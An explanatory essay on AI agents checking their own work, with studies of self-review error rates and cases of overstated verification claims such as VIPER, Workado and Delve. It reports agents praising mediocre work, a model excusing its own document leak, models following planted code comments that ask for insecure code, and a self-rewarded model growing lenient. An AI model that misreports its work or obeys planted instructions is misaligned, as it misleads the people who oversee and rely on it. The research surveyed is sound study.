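GPT-5.5's checks missed about half of its wrong solutions, and Claude Opus 4.8's missed about 42% of its own. These agents could run programs and inspect files, so they had much better evidence than a model that only rereads its answer.

The checks were still very useful. GPT-5.5 repaired about three quarters of the errors its checks exposed, which helped raise its success rate from 49% to 79%. A company using the agent should let it check its work. But a first check that found no errors raised the chance that a solution was right only from 49% to 64%, which is a weak basis for calling the solution verified.

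Luo and colleagues defined a clean check broadly. If an agent checked only that a file existed and found it, the check counted as clean, even if the agent never meant it to settle whether the whole task was done. Agents could also check again later. Language models classified the checks, and their labels matched human-reviewed labels on 20 runs between 77% and 87% of the time, so the percentages in the table could be off by several points.

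The small Qwen model's checks caught a larger share of its own errors than GPT-5.5's checks caught of its own. This is probably because a strong model's remaining errors are harder to spot, as OpenAI's figures for Auto-review also suggested. A model can therefore be more accurate overall and still miss a larger share of its own mistakes.

Evidence that strong models favor their own errors is mixed. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested models on checking the steps of difficult mathematical solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own solutions, which fits the Mirage result. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions rather than its own, so Gemini's errors may have been harder to catch. Lu and colleagues found that self-checking gave the smallest gains, but they tested older models.

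Solving a problem again may work better for strong models than it did in the Mirage study. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), models answered each question from the US law school admission test five times. On 1,037 questions, GPT-5 got about 28 wrong at first, and a majority vote over its five answers corrected 18 of them without spoiling any right ones. On a smaller test of 77 questions, voting corrected two of Claude Opus 4's errors but none of the few by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper concludes that repeated sampling does little for such models, but the larger test suggests otherwise. GPT-5 nearly always answered these multiple-choice questions correctly, so an agent's work may not benefit as much.

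Stronger models can also be too critical. Snorkel AI's *The self-critique paradox* (2025) describes a company test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 criticized and revised its answers to visual tasks five times. On tasks where it initially did well, accuracy fell from 98.1% to 56.9% because the model found faults that weren't there. The company grouped the tasks by their first scores, so some of the drop may be due to chance.

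Much of a modern model's self-checking happens before it gives an answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) counted about 19 checks per problem on intermediate steps and about 6 on the finished answer. The intermediate checks often fixed errors, whereas earlier studies cited in the paper found that checks on the finished answer mostly restated it. The agent's accuracy, *p* in the formula for accepted outputs, already includes the benefit of the intermediate checks, so a vendor that also presents them as a separate verification step is counting them twice.

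In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model accepted 31% of plausible wrong answers that it had not written and only 2% of wrong answers unrelated to the question. The paper's statistics imply that it accepted about 60% of its own wrong answers. A test with planted errors could therefore make a checker appear to miss about half as many errors as it would in use, or even fewer. Luo and colleagues did not test GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so their results cannot replace measurements on those models. A vendor making such measurements should use the agent's real mistakes instead of invented wrong answers.

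## When self-checking becomes more reliable

A model catches more of its own mistakes when it judges the work in a new conversation, when a tool gives it outside evidence, or when its developers have trained it to find errors. Training has produced the largest gains, mostly in mathematics.

### Judging the work in a new conversation

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, measured how much the conversation itself affects a model's judgment. They kept an action fixed and changed only where it appeared. In the baseline, the user pasted the action into a new conversation and asked the model to rate it. In a second format, the same action appeared as the model's own earlier message, and the user asked for a rating afterward. In a third, the model did the work and rated it in a single reply. They tested ten models on writing code and operating a computer.

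For code, they measured how well the ratings separated working patches (code changes) from broken ones, using a statistic called AUROC. This is the chance that the checker rates a randomly chosen patch that passes its tests higher than a randomly chosen patch that fails, with a tie counting as half. A checker that guesses scores 0.5, and one that always rates the passing patch higher scores 1.

AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a new conversation, 0.92 when the patch appeared as the model's earlier message, and 0.89 when the model rated the patch in the same reply. This means that, when comparing a working patch with a broken one, the model rated the broken one higher in about 1 pair in 100 under the best condition and 11 in 100 under the worst. Most of the decline came from higher ratings for broken patches. AUROC doesn't give a false acceptance rate, which depends on the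 rating a product requires for approval. But if a product requires a 7 and a broken patch's rating rises from 6 to 8, the patch is approved.

The effect on safety judgments could be larger. Khullar and colleagues planted comments in code that told the model to write insecure code, and kept only the patches where it followed those instructions. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it was presented as the model's own work. In an email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own last action. Large shifts toward rating its own action as riskier were only a fifth to a tenth as common.

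Telling the model who wrote the patch had little effect. In a new conversation, average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. More reasoning didn't reliably help either.

The refund shop should therefore check whether each refund was allowed by pasting the chat into a new session as a transcript, along with the policy and the order record, instead of asking the agent at the end of the chat. This takes little effort, but in Song's experiment a fresh context alone helped little. *QED* (2026) describes a system that writes mathematical proofs. The system at first used one model to write and check proofs in separate calls, and the model still often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs.

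An AUROC of 0.99 is also far from typical. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark. A separate agent running the same model then read each patch and estimated the chance that it was correct. Some of these agents were prompted to look for bugs before estimating.

| Model | Patches that passed | Average estimate | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, told to find bugs |
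|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.57 |

These reviewers did little better than guessing, even with a fresh context. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of this benchmark's tasks are broken, which may explain some of the gap, since a reviewer that approves a correct patch is marked wrong if a bad test rejects the patch. Khullar and colleagues used problems from the older SWE-bench. Some models had seen the answers to those problems in training, which may have made bad patches easier to recognize.

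Asking the reviewers to look for bugs made them less overconfident. They gave at least a 70% chance of success to 45% of failing patches, down from 72%. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that a later step would drop the new field from the output, and gave the fix 25%. But GPT-5.2-Codex simply lowered its estimates for good and bad patches alike, which a vendor could do by adjusting the numbers directly. The other two models' gains in AUROC could be due to chance, and the more critical review cost $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23.

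### Why tests on other models' work flatter a self-checker

Developers usually test a checker on saved examples with known answers, most of them written by people or other models. Khullar and colleagues found that a model's bias toward its own work was strongest when it had really produced that work, so these tests may miss the bias. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches by GPT-5, AUROC was 0.99 even in the formats that implied Claude had written them. A vendor could measure 0.99 in the laboratory, choose a pass mark on that basis, and have a checker that scores 0.89 in use.

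The bias did appear in some tests on other authors' work, particularly in judging risky computer actions. The experiments also used short, simple interactions, so the size of the effect after hours of agent work is unknown.

Planted errors have a similar problem. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted mistakes such as "3 + 4 = 6" into the reasoning of small and medium-sized models solving school mathematics problems (*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*). Three DeepSeek-R1 models reached the right final answer 55% to 78% of the time even though the written reasoning still contained the error.

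The models almost never recovered from their natural errors. Phan and colleagues put the recovery rate at 1.9% or less, but they divide by all the problems, including those with nothing to recover from. Their figures imply that the same three models recovered in about 7% to 11% of the school problems where the reasoning had gone wrong, which is still far below the rate for planted errors. Part of the difference must come from difficulty, because a planted error can land in a problem the model finds easy, while its natural errors occur in problems it finds hard.

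### Self-checking as a measure of confidence

A self-check that can't approve or reject an answer may still help a product decide which answers to send to a person. But the probability the model gave to its chosen answer is a signal that takes less computation, because a developer can read it without asking a second question.

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared the two approaches using five small open-weight models and multiple-choice questions. After the model chose an answer, Phalod asked it whether that answer was correct and recorded the probability it gave to "True". One alternative measure was the total probability of the words in the chosen option. The other was the average of the words' log probabilities, which avoided penalizing long options.

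The results for Qwen-7B, the strongest self-checker, depend heavily on the questions. ARC-Challenge consists of difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA of questions that invite common misconceptions. For each signal, the error columns cover only the half of the answers with the highest confidence.

| Confidence signal | ARC-Challenge AUROC | ARC-Challenge errors | TruthfulQA AUROC | TruthfulQA errors |
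|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average word probability | 0.555 | 36.2% | 0.593 | 39.2% |
| Self-check | 0.886 | 12.1% | 0.667 | 35.1% |
| Total probability | 0.753 | 14.8% | 0.742 | 25.7% |

On the science questions, the self-check was clearly better than the average and slightly better than the total. On the misconceptions, the total probability was much better, and it needed no second question. A model that has learned a misconception will probably endorse it again when asked. Selecting by total probability sometimes gave a different answer, so the signals weren't tested on exactly the same set of answers.

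Some models' self-checks did worse than guessing. TinyLlama's had an AUROC of 0.363 on TruthfulQA, so it tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. A distilled DeepSeek model about the size of Qwen-7B gained nothing from self-checking on either set. These models are tiny by current standards and chose from fixed options, so the results are weak evidence of how a leading agent would perform. A vendor that charges for a self-check should still make the same comparison, to show that the check beats the signal the model provides for free.

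### Evidence from outside the model

Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers could read and search the code but couldn't run it. An agent that can run a program, search the web or query a database can check its work against new information. The model still chooses what to look up and interprets the result, but the result itself comes from outside the model.

Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, Aletheia, shows that the benefit depends on the tool. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports that without tools the underlying model often cited papers that didn't exist. Internet access alone didn't fix this. After extensive training in using search, the model invented far fewer papers, but it still made subtler mistakes. In one answer, it cited a real 1976 paper by Galambos for a "classical result" that the paper doesn't contain.

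Running Python code reduced calculation errors only slightly, which Feng and colleagues attribute to the model already being good at calculation. A tool helps most where the model is weak and the tool is reliable. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026) uses scripts that do exact symbolic algebra to check critical claims in a proof. The algebra is reliable, but a model still has to write a script that tests the right claim.

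Direct observation doesn't remove overconfidence either. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models as embodied agents, which carry out tasks in a physical or simulated environment. All eight judged their performance more accurately after acting than they had predicted it, but they still generally overestimated how much they had completed.

A vendor can measure how much a tool contributes to a self-check by running the same check with the tool switched off. If the check then misses most of the errors it caught before, the product label should name the tool. "The agent compared the refund with the payment record" is a much stronger statement than "the agent verified its work", and it's easier to test.

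### Training a model to find its own errors

Developers can also train a model to judge its own answers. *FABSVer* (2026) describes the usual method, in which a model solves a problem and then labels its solution right or wrong. A program checks the solution against the known answer and rewards the model if the label is correct.

Without a known answer, the reward has to come from a model's judgment, which can go badly wrong. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) found that a model rewarded according to its own verdicts became too lenient. Its rewards rose because it approved more of its own output, so the researchers had to add a stabilizing step.

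A right-or-wrong label also doesn't show where the mistake is. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, addressed this by showing one copy of a model the correct solution next to the attempt, which makes the flaw much easier to find. They then trained a second copy to produce the first copy's criticism without seeing the correct solution. In use, the second copy criticizes an attempt, the original model revises it, and the cycle repeats.

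The test used Qwen3-8B on its hardest science problems, which it had failed in every earlier attempt. It solved 1.5% of them without checking, 2.1% with an untrained self-check, and 21.0% with the trained checker. On a somewhat easier set, the untrained check made almost no difference (11.4% against 11.5%), while the trained one raised the score to 42.4%. A model about 30 times larger, without checking, solved 8.0% of the hardest set and 23.6% of the easier one.

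This is strong evidence that the ability to criticize can improve separately from the ability to solve. But 79% of the hardest problems still ended with a wrong answer. The checker is also a retrained copy, so a vendor can't cite the result as evidence for a product that only asks an ordinary model to check its work again.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a different kind of self-report. The model is trained to write a confession, separate from its answer, that discloses whether it broke its instructions or cheated. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, so admitting to a rigged test earns a reward instead of a penalty. Across tests meant to provoke misbehavior, OpenAI reports that the model misbehaved without confessing 4.4% of the time. This training could reduce the false work reports that coding agents write. But a model can confess only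 what it recognizes as a violation, so an agent that sincerely took "fine, whatever" as consent would not report acting without permission.

### The best case: mathematical proofs

Written mathematical proofs provide the best evidence that models can now check their own work. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) started with a model that tended to call its own proofs correct even when a separate checker easily found flaws. Mathematicians scored proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the researchers trained a checker to predict those scores. The checker could earn full reward by scoring a bad proof correctly but inventing its faults, so they trained another model to check whether the faults were real.

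They then trained the proof writer to assess itself. Leaving aside a requirement about format, the reward was

**0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment)**

A model gets no reward for writing a worthless proof and calling it perfect. It gets a reward of 0.24 if it correctly describes what is wrong with the proof, and 1 if it writes a perfect proof and recognizes it as perfect. Admitting a failure therefore always brings a higher reward than hiding it, provided the checker notices the failure.

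The resulting model wrote, checked and revised its proofs, stopping when a proof had passed 64 separate checks. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the proofs. On the problems it didn't fully solve, the model could usually identify the real flaws in its attempts.

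Careful prompting can achieve something similar without training. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) instructs the checking model to examine every step, report faults without repairing them, and separate errors that break the argument from steps that need more justification. Feng and colleagues note that this method brought GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 to gold-medal level.

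The most useful error rates come from Nvidia's entry in the 2026 IMO, which scored 30 out of 42 from the official graders, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, used three versions of one model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. All three wrote proofs, and the two they had retrained also checked them, so this is close to self-critique. A proof passed only if all 16 checks gave it full marks. They later audited different rules on 300 proofs from a set of practice problems:

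| Checker and rule | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, 8 of 8 checks | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Version trained by reinforcement learning, 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Version trained on example proofs and reviews, 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both retrained versions, 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both retrained versions, at least 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |

This panel had an excellent false acceptance rate of 1.1%, but it also rejected four out of five correct proofs. At these rates, if a shop's agent made 800 correct refund decisions, the checker would approve about 150 of them. In the competition, a rejected proof only caused a delay, because the system could revise it and try again. Relaxing the rule by two checks let through 15 times as many wrong proofs.

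The audit also relied on other AI models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to decide which proofs were correct, so it can't reveal errors that all the models share. Such errors occurred at the IMO. The panel unanimously accepted proofs for four problems, and all four earned full marks. For the other two, the system submitted its best remaining attempts. Both the system and the outside models scored these attempts too generously, so their totals came to about 32, two points too high.

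The case for self-critique is therefore strong for competition proofs. Everything needed to check such a proof is on the page, the problem is precise, and developers can run many attempts and checks. Answers to research problems are harder to check. Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on 700 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. Its checker approved answers to 212 of them. Mathematicians could give a definite verdict on 200 of those answers and found 137 (68.5%) fundamentally flawed.

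The checker could still be useful. If all 488 missing answers would have been wrong, it let a wrong answer through on about 22% of the problems Aletheia failed to solve. If a refund agent is right 80% of the time, and a checker accepts 22% of its wrong decisions and 95% of its correct ones, nearly 95% of the accepted decisions will be right. The Erdős problems were so hard that few of Aletheia's answers were right, so most of the answers that passed were wrong.

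Another 50 of the 200 answers were valid mathematics but answered a question Erdős hadn't meant to ask, often a trivial one. Only 13 correctly answered the question he intended. Feng and colleagues write that the model tends to pick the easiest reading of an ambiguous question, and the checker evidently accepted that reading too. The study used a model from November 2025. In February 2026, two runs of Aletheia with stronger models each answered the same 6 of 10 research problems, and experts judged 4 answers right in one run and 5 in the other.

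A support agent's work has both difficulties, because what customers say is ambiguous and nobody can check mathematically whether they consented. Training might still make self-checking more reliable if a company collected enough conversations with expert verdicts, but results on proofs don't show that it would.

### Separating the builder from the evaluator

In March 2026, Anthropic published an engineer's account of using Claude to build complete applications over several hours. When agents evaluated their own work, they praised it confidently even when it was plainly mediocre. The engineer therefore used separate agents to build and evaluate, both running on Claude.

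Before each stage, the builder and evaluator agents agreed in writing on what would count as finished. One stage had 27 criteria. When the builder finished, the evaluator opened the application in a browser, clicked through it like a user, and graded it. If any grade fell below a fixed threshold, the builder got the work back with a list of faults. This is a form of same-model review, but the evaluator has a fresh context, a written specification and evidence from the running program.

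Making a separate evaluator skeptical was much easier than making the builder critical of its own work, but separation alone didn't make the evaluator strict. In early runs, it found real problems, then came up with reasons to dismiss them and approved the work. It also tested superficially. The engineer spent several rounds reading its logs, finding verdicts that seemed wrong, and rewriting its instructions. Even then, the evaluator missed bugs in deeply nested features.

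In one comparison, a single agent built a video-game maker whose games didn't respond to the controls, while a full system with an evaluator and a planning agent built one that worked. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator, because the full system also had the planning agent and cost over 20 times as much. One engineer judged the results, and the account gives no false acceptance rate.

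When Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer cut the evaluation to a check at the end of the build. The evaluator had become an unnecessary expense on tasks the new model already did reliably. It still helped on harder tasks, such as building a music-production program, where it found that the record button switched on and off but captured no sound.

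## Cases of overstated assurance and how readers respond to labels

Most buyers see only a claim in an advertisement or a badge on a web page, not the evaluator's logs or the theorem behind it, and they have to decide how much of their own checking it can replace. In one well-documented case, the claim was that a computer chip had been proved correct.

### VIPER, a microprocessor sold as proved

In the 1980s, the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a research station of the British Ministry of Defence, designed a simple microprocessor called VIPER for equipment whose failure could kill people. The ministry licensed Charter Technologies to commercialize the work. According to a 1988 advertisement, VIPER was the first microprocessor on the market to have both a formal specification and "a proof that the chip conforms to it".

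NASA commissioned Computational Logic, a company in Texas, to review the work. *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991) explains that RSRE had described the chip at four levels. The top level states what each instruction does to the registers and memory, as a programmer would see it. The major-state level divides an instruction into phases, such as fetching it and doing the arithmetic. The block level describes the main parts of the chip, and the gate level lists the logic gates that the manufacturers would build. To prove that the design conformed to its specification, RSRE needed proofs linking each level to the next, from the top level down to the gates.

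| Levels compared | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top and major-state | Proof by hand at RSRE | Invalid, because the major-state description had errors |
| Top and major-state | Machine-checked proof by Avra Cohn at Cambridge | Complete, using corrected descriptions |
| Major-state and block | None | Cohn considered a proof and dropped the idea |
| Top and block | Machine-assisted analysis by Cohn | Unfinished |
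| Block and gates | Simulation at RSRE | Incomplete |

The only finished proof therefore linked the two most abstract levels. It took Cohn six months and more than a million inference steps, but it did not support the claim about the chip, because nothing connected the major-state level to the hardware. It did expose mistakes that the hand proof had missed. For example, the major-state description checked whether the previous instruction was legal, instead of the one the processor had just fetched. The chips didn't have this fault, because they weren't built from that description.

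Cohn then tried to link the top level directly to the block level. She worked out what the block-level design would compute for every type of instruction, but did not prove that the results matched the top level. For example, when VIPER adds two 32-bit numbers, the top level produces a 34-bit result and the block level a 33-bit result, and both keep the last 32 bits. Proving that those 32 bits are the same required theorems about strings of bits that nobody had yet developed for Cohn's software, even though the match looks obvious. For other instructions, the match was much less obvious. RSRE's designers read through the results and found no clear errors.

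RSRE checked the gates with a method it called "intelligent exhaustion", which is a way to cover every case without simulating each one separately. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If the first input is 0, the output is 0 whatever the second input is, so one simulation with the second input marked "unknown" covers two cases. RSRE ran more than 6,000 such patterns and found design errors that ordinary simulation would almost certainly have missed, but nobody proved that the patterns covered every case.

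The method was also impractical for 32-bit arithmetic, because the number of patterns needed to check the carry from an *n*-bit adder grows roughly as 2ⁿ⁺², which is 64 for 4 bits and about 17 billion for 32. RSRE therefore simulated the arithmetic unit in 4-bit slices and relied on ordinary engineering arguments about how eight slices worked together.

A complete chain would still have left out some of VIPER's safety features. VIPER halts if the memory takes too long to respond, but the top-level specification doesn't represent time or include this behavior. It also never defines signed numbers, so a programmer could not have used it to prove that a program adding −2 and 5 produces 3.

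Brock and Hunt concluded that VIPER "has not been formally verified". They accepted that RSRE had verified it "in the traditional hardware engineering sense", with extensive simulation and informal checks. RSRE could have called the chip verified in the broad sense common among engineers, but the word "proof" was an overstatement.

The reviewers weren't entirely neutral, since they compared VIPER throughout with the FM8502, a processor from Hunt's own research. But Cohn, whom RSRE had hired to do the proofs, had reached a similar conclusion. She warned people to take great care in calling the block model "verified", because she had only analyzed it.

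VIPER's project leader, John Kershaw, replied in the review's foreword. He acknowledged that the proof was incomplete in several areas concerning computer arithmetic, but said that careful informal argument, simulation and tests of real chips made his team confident in the design. RSRE had also replaced intelligent exhaustion with a more automatic method, which in August 1989 confirmed the low-level design of a later version of VIPER, except for some comparison circuits with too many inputs to analyze.

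Kershaw also accepted Fetzer's point that nobody can strictly claim a proof of a physical device. That point applies to every chip, and it doesn't answer Brock and Hunt's main objection. They were asking whether one description of the design matched another, a mathematical question that RSRE could in principle have settled.

People disagreed about whether exhaustive simulation counts as proof, and the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1991) writes in *The fangs of the VIPER* that the controversy revealed fundamental disagreement about the meaning of "proof". He is only partly right, because the claim failed under either meaning. RSRE had not shown that its simulation was exhaustive, and Cohn had not finished the proof above it.

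### What VIPER's customers relied on

In April 1988, a defence minister told Parliament that he expected VIPER to be used in critical defence equipment from the early 1990s (Hansard, 1988). Cohn's critical report reached RSRE the next month. Charter said it did not see her findings until mid-1989.

VIPER's first commercial customer, the Australian company Teknis, learned even later that academics disputed the chip's proof. *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS* (Windley, 1990) reproduces a *Computer Weekly* article reporting that Teknis had by then been working with the chip for 18 months. It was building a control system for railway signals and crossings around VIPER, in a project worth 12 million Australian dollars. Teknis threatened to sue both the ministry and Charter for misrepresentation.

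Marconi, which was making VIPER circuits under a ministry contract, had not been shown Cohn's report or the review for NASA either. The people who most needed the criticism therefore depended on hearing it from the organizations that had made the claim.

The ministry replied that the dispute was "a matter of interpretation of the words" and that no VIPER chip was known to have failed. The lack of known failures is weak evidence, because Marconi was still making prototypes and had no commercial orders.

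Charter did not last much longer. Hansard shows that it had liquidators by June 1991, when a member of Parliament asked whether they had approached the defence secretary and was told they had not.

### A text detector advertised as 98 percent accurate

American law requires a company to have adequate evidence for an objective claim before advertising it. The company can break the law even if the claim later turns out to be true, because customers are entitled to assume that the seller already had grounds for it.

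The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this rule, applied it to Workado. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes the company's tool for detecting AI-written text, which Workado claimed was over 98% accurate across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude.

According to the FTC's complaint, Workado had no competent and reliable evidence for that figure. The complaint also alleged that the model behind the detector was trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers submitted marketing copy. The detector was about 53% accurate in testing on non-academic text.

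These remain allegations. The FTC can issue a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, and Workado settled, so no judge weighed the evidence.

The FTC's 53% figure is also ambiguous. The press announcement calls it the accuracy rate on general-purpose content, and quotes an official who said the product "did no better than a coin toss". But according to the legal notice, the detector correctly classified about 53% of non-academic text *generated by AI*. If the notice is exact, the detector missed about 47% of AI-written text, and the figure doesn't show how often it wrongly flagged human writing, which a coin toss would do half the time. A detector that caught 53% of AI text and never flagged human writing would be right about 76.5% of the time on an even mix of the two, which is poor but much better than a coin toss.

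Both figures are far below 98%, so Workado's claim was overstated either way. The ambiguity shows why a single accuracy figure is a bad summary of a checker, even when a regulator quotes it.

The FTC approved the final order by a vote of 3–0. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit gives the date as August 28, 2025. Workado may make claims about how well its detection products work only if the claims are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. The FTC says the company must also keep that evidence, notify eligible customers and file compliance reports. The proposed order required Workado to post a description of the evidence on the product's web page within a day of making a claim. The FTC lists no fine among the terms, but each violation of a final order can cost up to $53,088.

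Workado's 98% figure might have been accurate for academic essays. The FTC described a mismatch between the material the model was built for and the material customers gave it. An agent vendor could easily make the same mistake by measuring its checker on short coding problems and advertising the result to shops that use agents to issue refunds.

It is less clear how much evidence is enough. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, says that the standard for AI performance claims is still developing but will probably require information about how the company trained and tested the model. "Verified" is also harder to test than "98 percent". It implies that some check took place, so a vendor with no record of one would be in a weak position, but a vendor whose model reread its own answers could at least argue that it had done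 what it promised.

State governments are now challenging broader claims about safety. On November 23, 2026, Oregon and Virginia announced lawsuits over the chatbot Grok against SpaceX, its social media business X Corp., and the former xAI companies that developed Grok. Robinson (2026), in *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety*, reports that the states accuse the companies of telling users that their products were safe and their safeguards effective while Grok was producing sexualized images of children and nonconsenting adults. A nonprofit estimated from a sample that Grok made roughly 3 million sexualized images on X over 11 days, but it did not assess how many of the people shown had consented.

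Virginia's case rests entirely on alleged misrepresentation and concealment, while Oregon also challenges the product's design. No court has ruled on the allegations. If Virginia wins, sellers would have reason to worry about claims like "safe" and "effective safeguards" as well as percentages.

### Agent washing

Securities law separately protects investors by punishing material misstatements, which are false or misleading statements about something a reasonable investor would consider important. Leaving out a fact can also be unlawful if it makes the rest of the statement misleading.

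*Agent Washing*, an article on Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum by Chandrasekhar, Pedersen and Rodel, partners at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, applies these rules to AI agents. "AI washing" means overstating how much AI a company uses or what that AI can do. The article uses "agent washing" to mean calling ordinary automation an agent, exaggerating an agent's independence or reliability, or playing down the risks of using one.

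They argue that claims about agents carry more legal risk because they are more specific. A company's statement that its AI "assists with analysis" is hard to disprove. If the company says that its agent "reviews contracts" or "executes trades", anyone with access to the records can compare the claim with what the agent did, how often it failed and how much of the work people did. In the refund shop, if an employee has to approve every payment, the vendor should not tell investors that its agent issues refunds on its own.

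If specific claims are easier to challenge, a cautious lawyer may prefer a vague one, although the article doesn't draw this conclusion. A vendor that publishes a false acceptance rate of 20%, for example, gives its critics a number to use against it. "Verified" avoids this problem because it sounds concrete to a buyer but doesn't identify a method or an error rate that a plaintiff could check.

Chandrasekhar and colleagues warn that a company may also mislead investors if it promotes its agents but leaves out serious limits on their reliability. They recommend that companies support claims about capability with test results, deployment records, limits on scope and defined rules for human review, and keep the documentation. They wrote the article to warn clients about where lawsuits may come from, so it isn't evidence of how courts will treat such claims.

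Shareholders have begun to sue companies over statements about AI in general. Law360's *AI Governance Tips For Avoiding Securities Suits* describes a class action in a California federal court against the lending platform Upstart. An investor's lawsuit does little for the shop that bought a bad checker. The shop would have to rely on its contract or on consumer and advertising law.

### The allegations against Delve

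Some labels come with a report from an outside auditor. One is SOC 2, a voluntary framework that many American companies require of their software suppliers. An independent accounting firm examines evidence about a supplier's security measures and writes a report on them, which the supplier can show to its customers.

Delve, a startup founded in 2023, sells software that it says uses AI agents to speed up this process. In March 2026, an anonymous writer who claimed to work for one of its customers accused it of fraud. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) alleges that the company faked evidence and wrote auditors' conclusions for them, and that the auditors approved the reports without a real examination.

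One allegation concerns Delve's "trust pages", which its customers publish to show how secure they are. DeepDelver says the page for the writer's own company was complete before anyone there had done any work. It listed a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system, and simulations of data recovery, although the company had done neither. The list was the same after the company finished the process. If this is accurate, the page could not have been based on the results of any check.

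DeepDelver also says that the platform offered ready-made board meeting minutes and security incident records, which customers could accept with a click. According to the post, Delve's own AI assistant told the writer more than half the time that the evidence in the platform was insufficient.

Delve denied the accusations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that the company does not issue compliance reports. According to the response, Delve collects information, gives auditors access to it and provides a draft report, and licensed auditors then test the security measures independently and issue the final report. The response also says that the minutes and policies were templates for customers to edit, and that reports resemble one another because companies adopt the same standard measures.

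Both replies are partly persuasive. Two companies that encrypt their laptops will describe this in similar words, so similar reports are weak evidence of fraud. Identical conclusions written before the auditor has seen any evidence would be a stronger sign of it. A template is reasonable for a policy, which states what a company intends to do. Minutes record something that happened, so a template for them should leave the facts blank. If it already describes a meeting that never took place, it is false.

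In a later post, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, was more conciliatory in places. Kaushik apologized to customers and wrote that the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standards. Delve offered all active customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, removed some audit firms from its network, and stopped any automation that interacted with audits. It also promised to make clear that its templates were only starting points.

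These changes weaken Delve's first response, which had described its partners as established, accredited firms, but they don't amount to an admission of fraud. They also address the points where DeepDelver said Delve and the auditors were no longer separate.

Kaushik also said that the posts came from an attacker who had bought Delve's product under false pretenses, stolen internal data and used it in a smear campaign with fabricated claims. A theft would be serious, but it wouldn't make the documents false. Kaushik refers to the leaked file as "our audit tracking spreadsheet", which suggests that at least this document was real. But DeepDelver is anonymous, and the claim that named executives knew about a fraud needs much stronger evidence than one customer's experience with the software.

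The startup accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Delve's chief operating officer described this as "parting ways".

The dispute has also reached the courts. Delve had helped with the security certifications of LiteLLM, widely used open-source software for connecting to AI models. In March 2026, attackers stole the credentials used to publish LiteLLM and released two malicious versions. Mercor, an AI recruiting company, was among those affected. ComplianceHub.Wiki, a trade site, reports that a class action filed in Texas names Mercor, Delve and LiteLLM's developer as defendants. The plaintiffs allege that Delve fabricated at least 494 compliance reports. As of that April 2026 report, the allegations were unproven and no court had found any defendant liable.

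The plaintiffs may find it hard to connect the certificates to the stolen data. Mercor was not a Delve customer, so the plaintiffs have to show that LiteLLM's certificates influenced decisions further down the chain. Even an honest audit might not have prevented this attack, since auditors examine a company's security measures over a limited period and attackers sometimes get past good security. LiteLLM left Delve after the breach and announced that it would seek new certification through a competitor. The complaint treats this as a tacit admission that the old certificates were inadequate, but LiteLLM might have left simply because customers no longer trusted Delve.

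### When a label replaces a check

DeepDelver's account also describes how a doubtful customer came to accept a label. The writer's company worried that ready-made evidence would never pass an audit. Delve's staff allegedly replied that no customer had ever failed one, and kept mentioning well-known companies that used the product. The writer eventually decided that if Delve was good enough for those companies, it must be doing something right.

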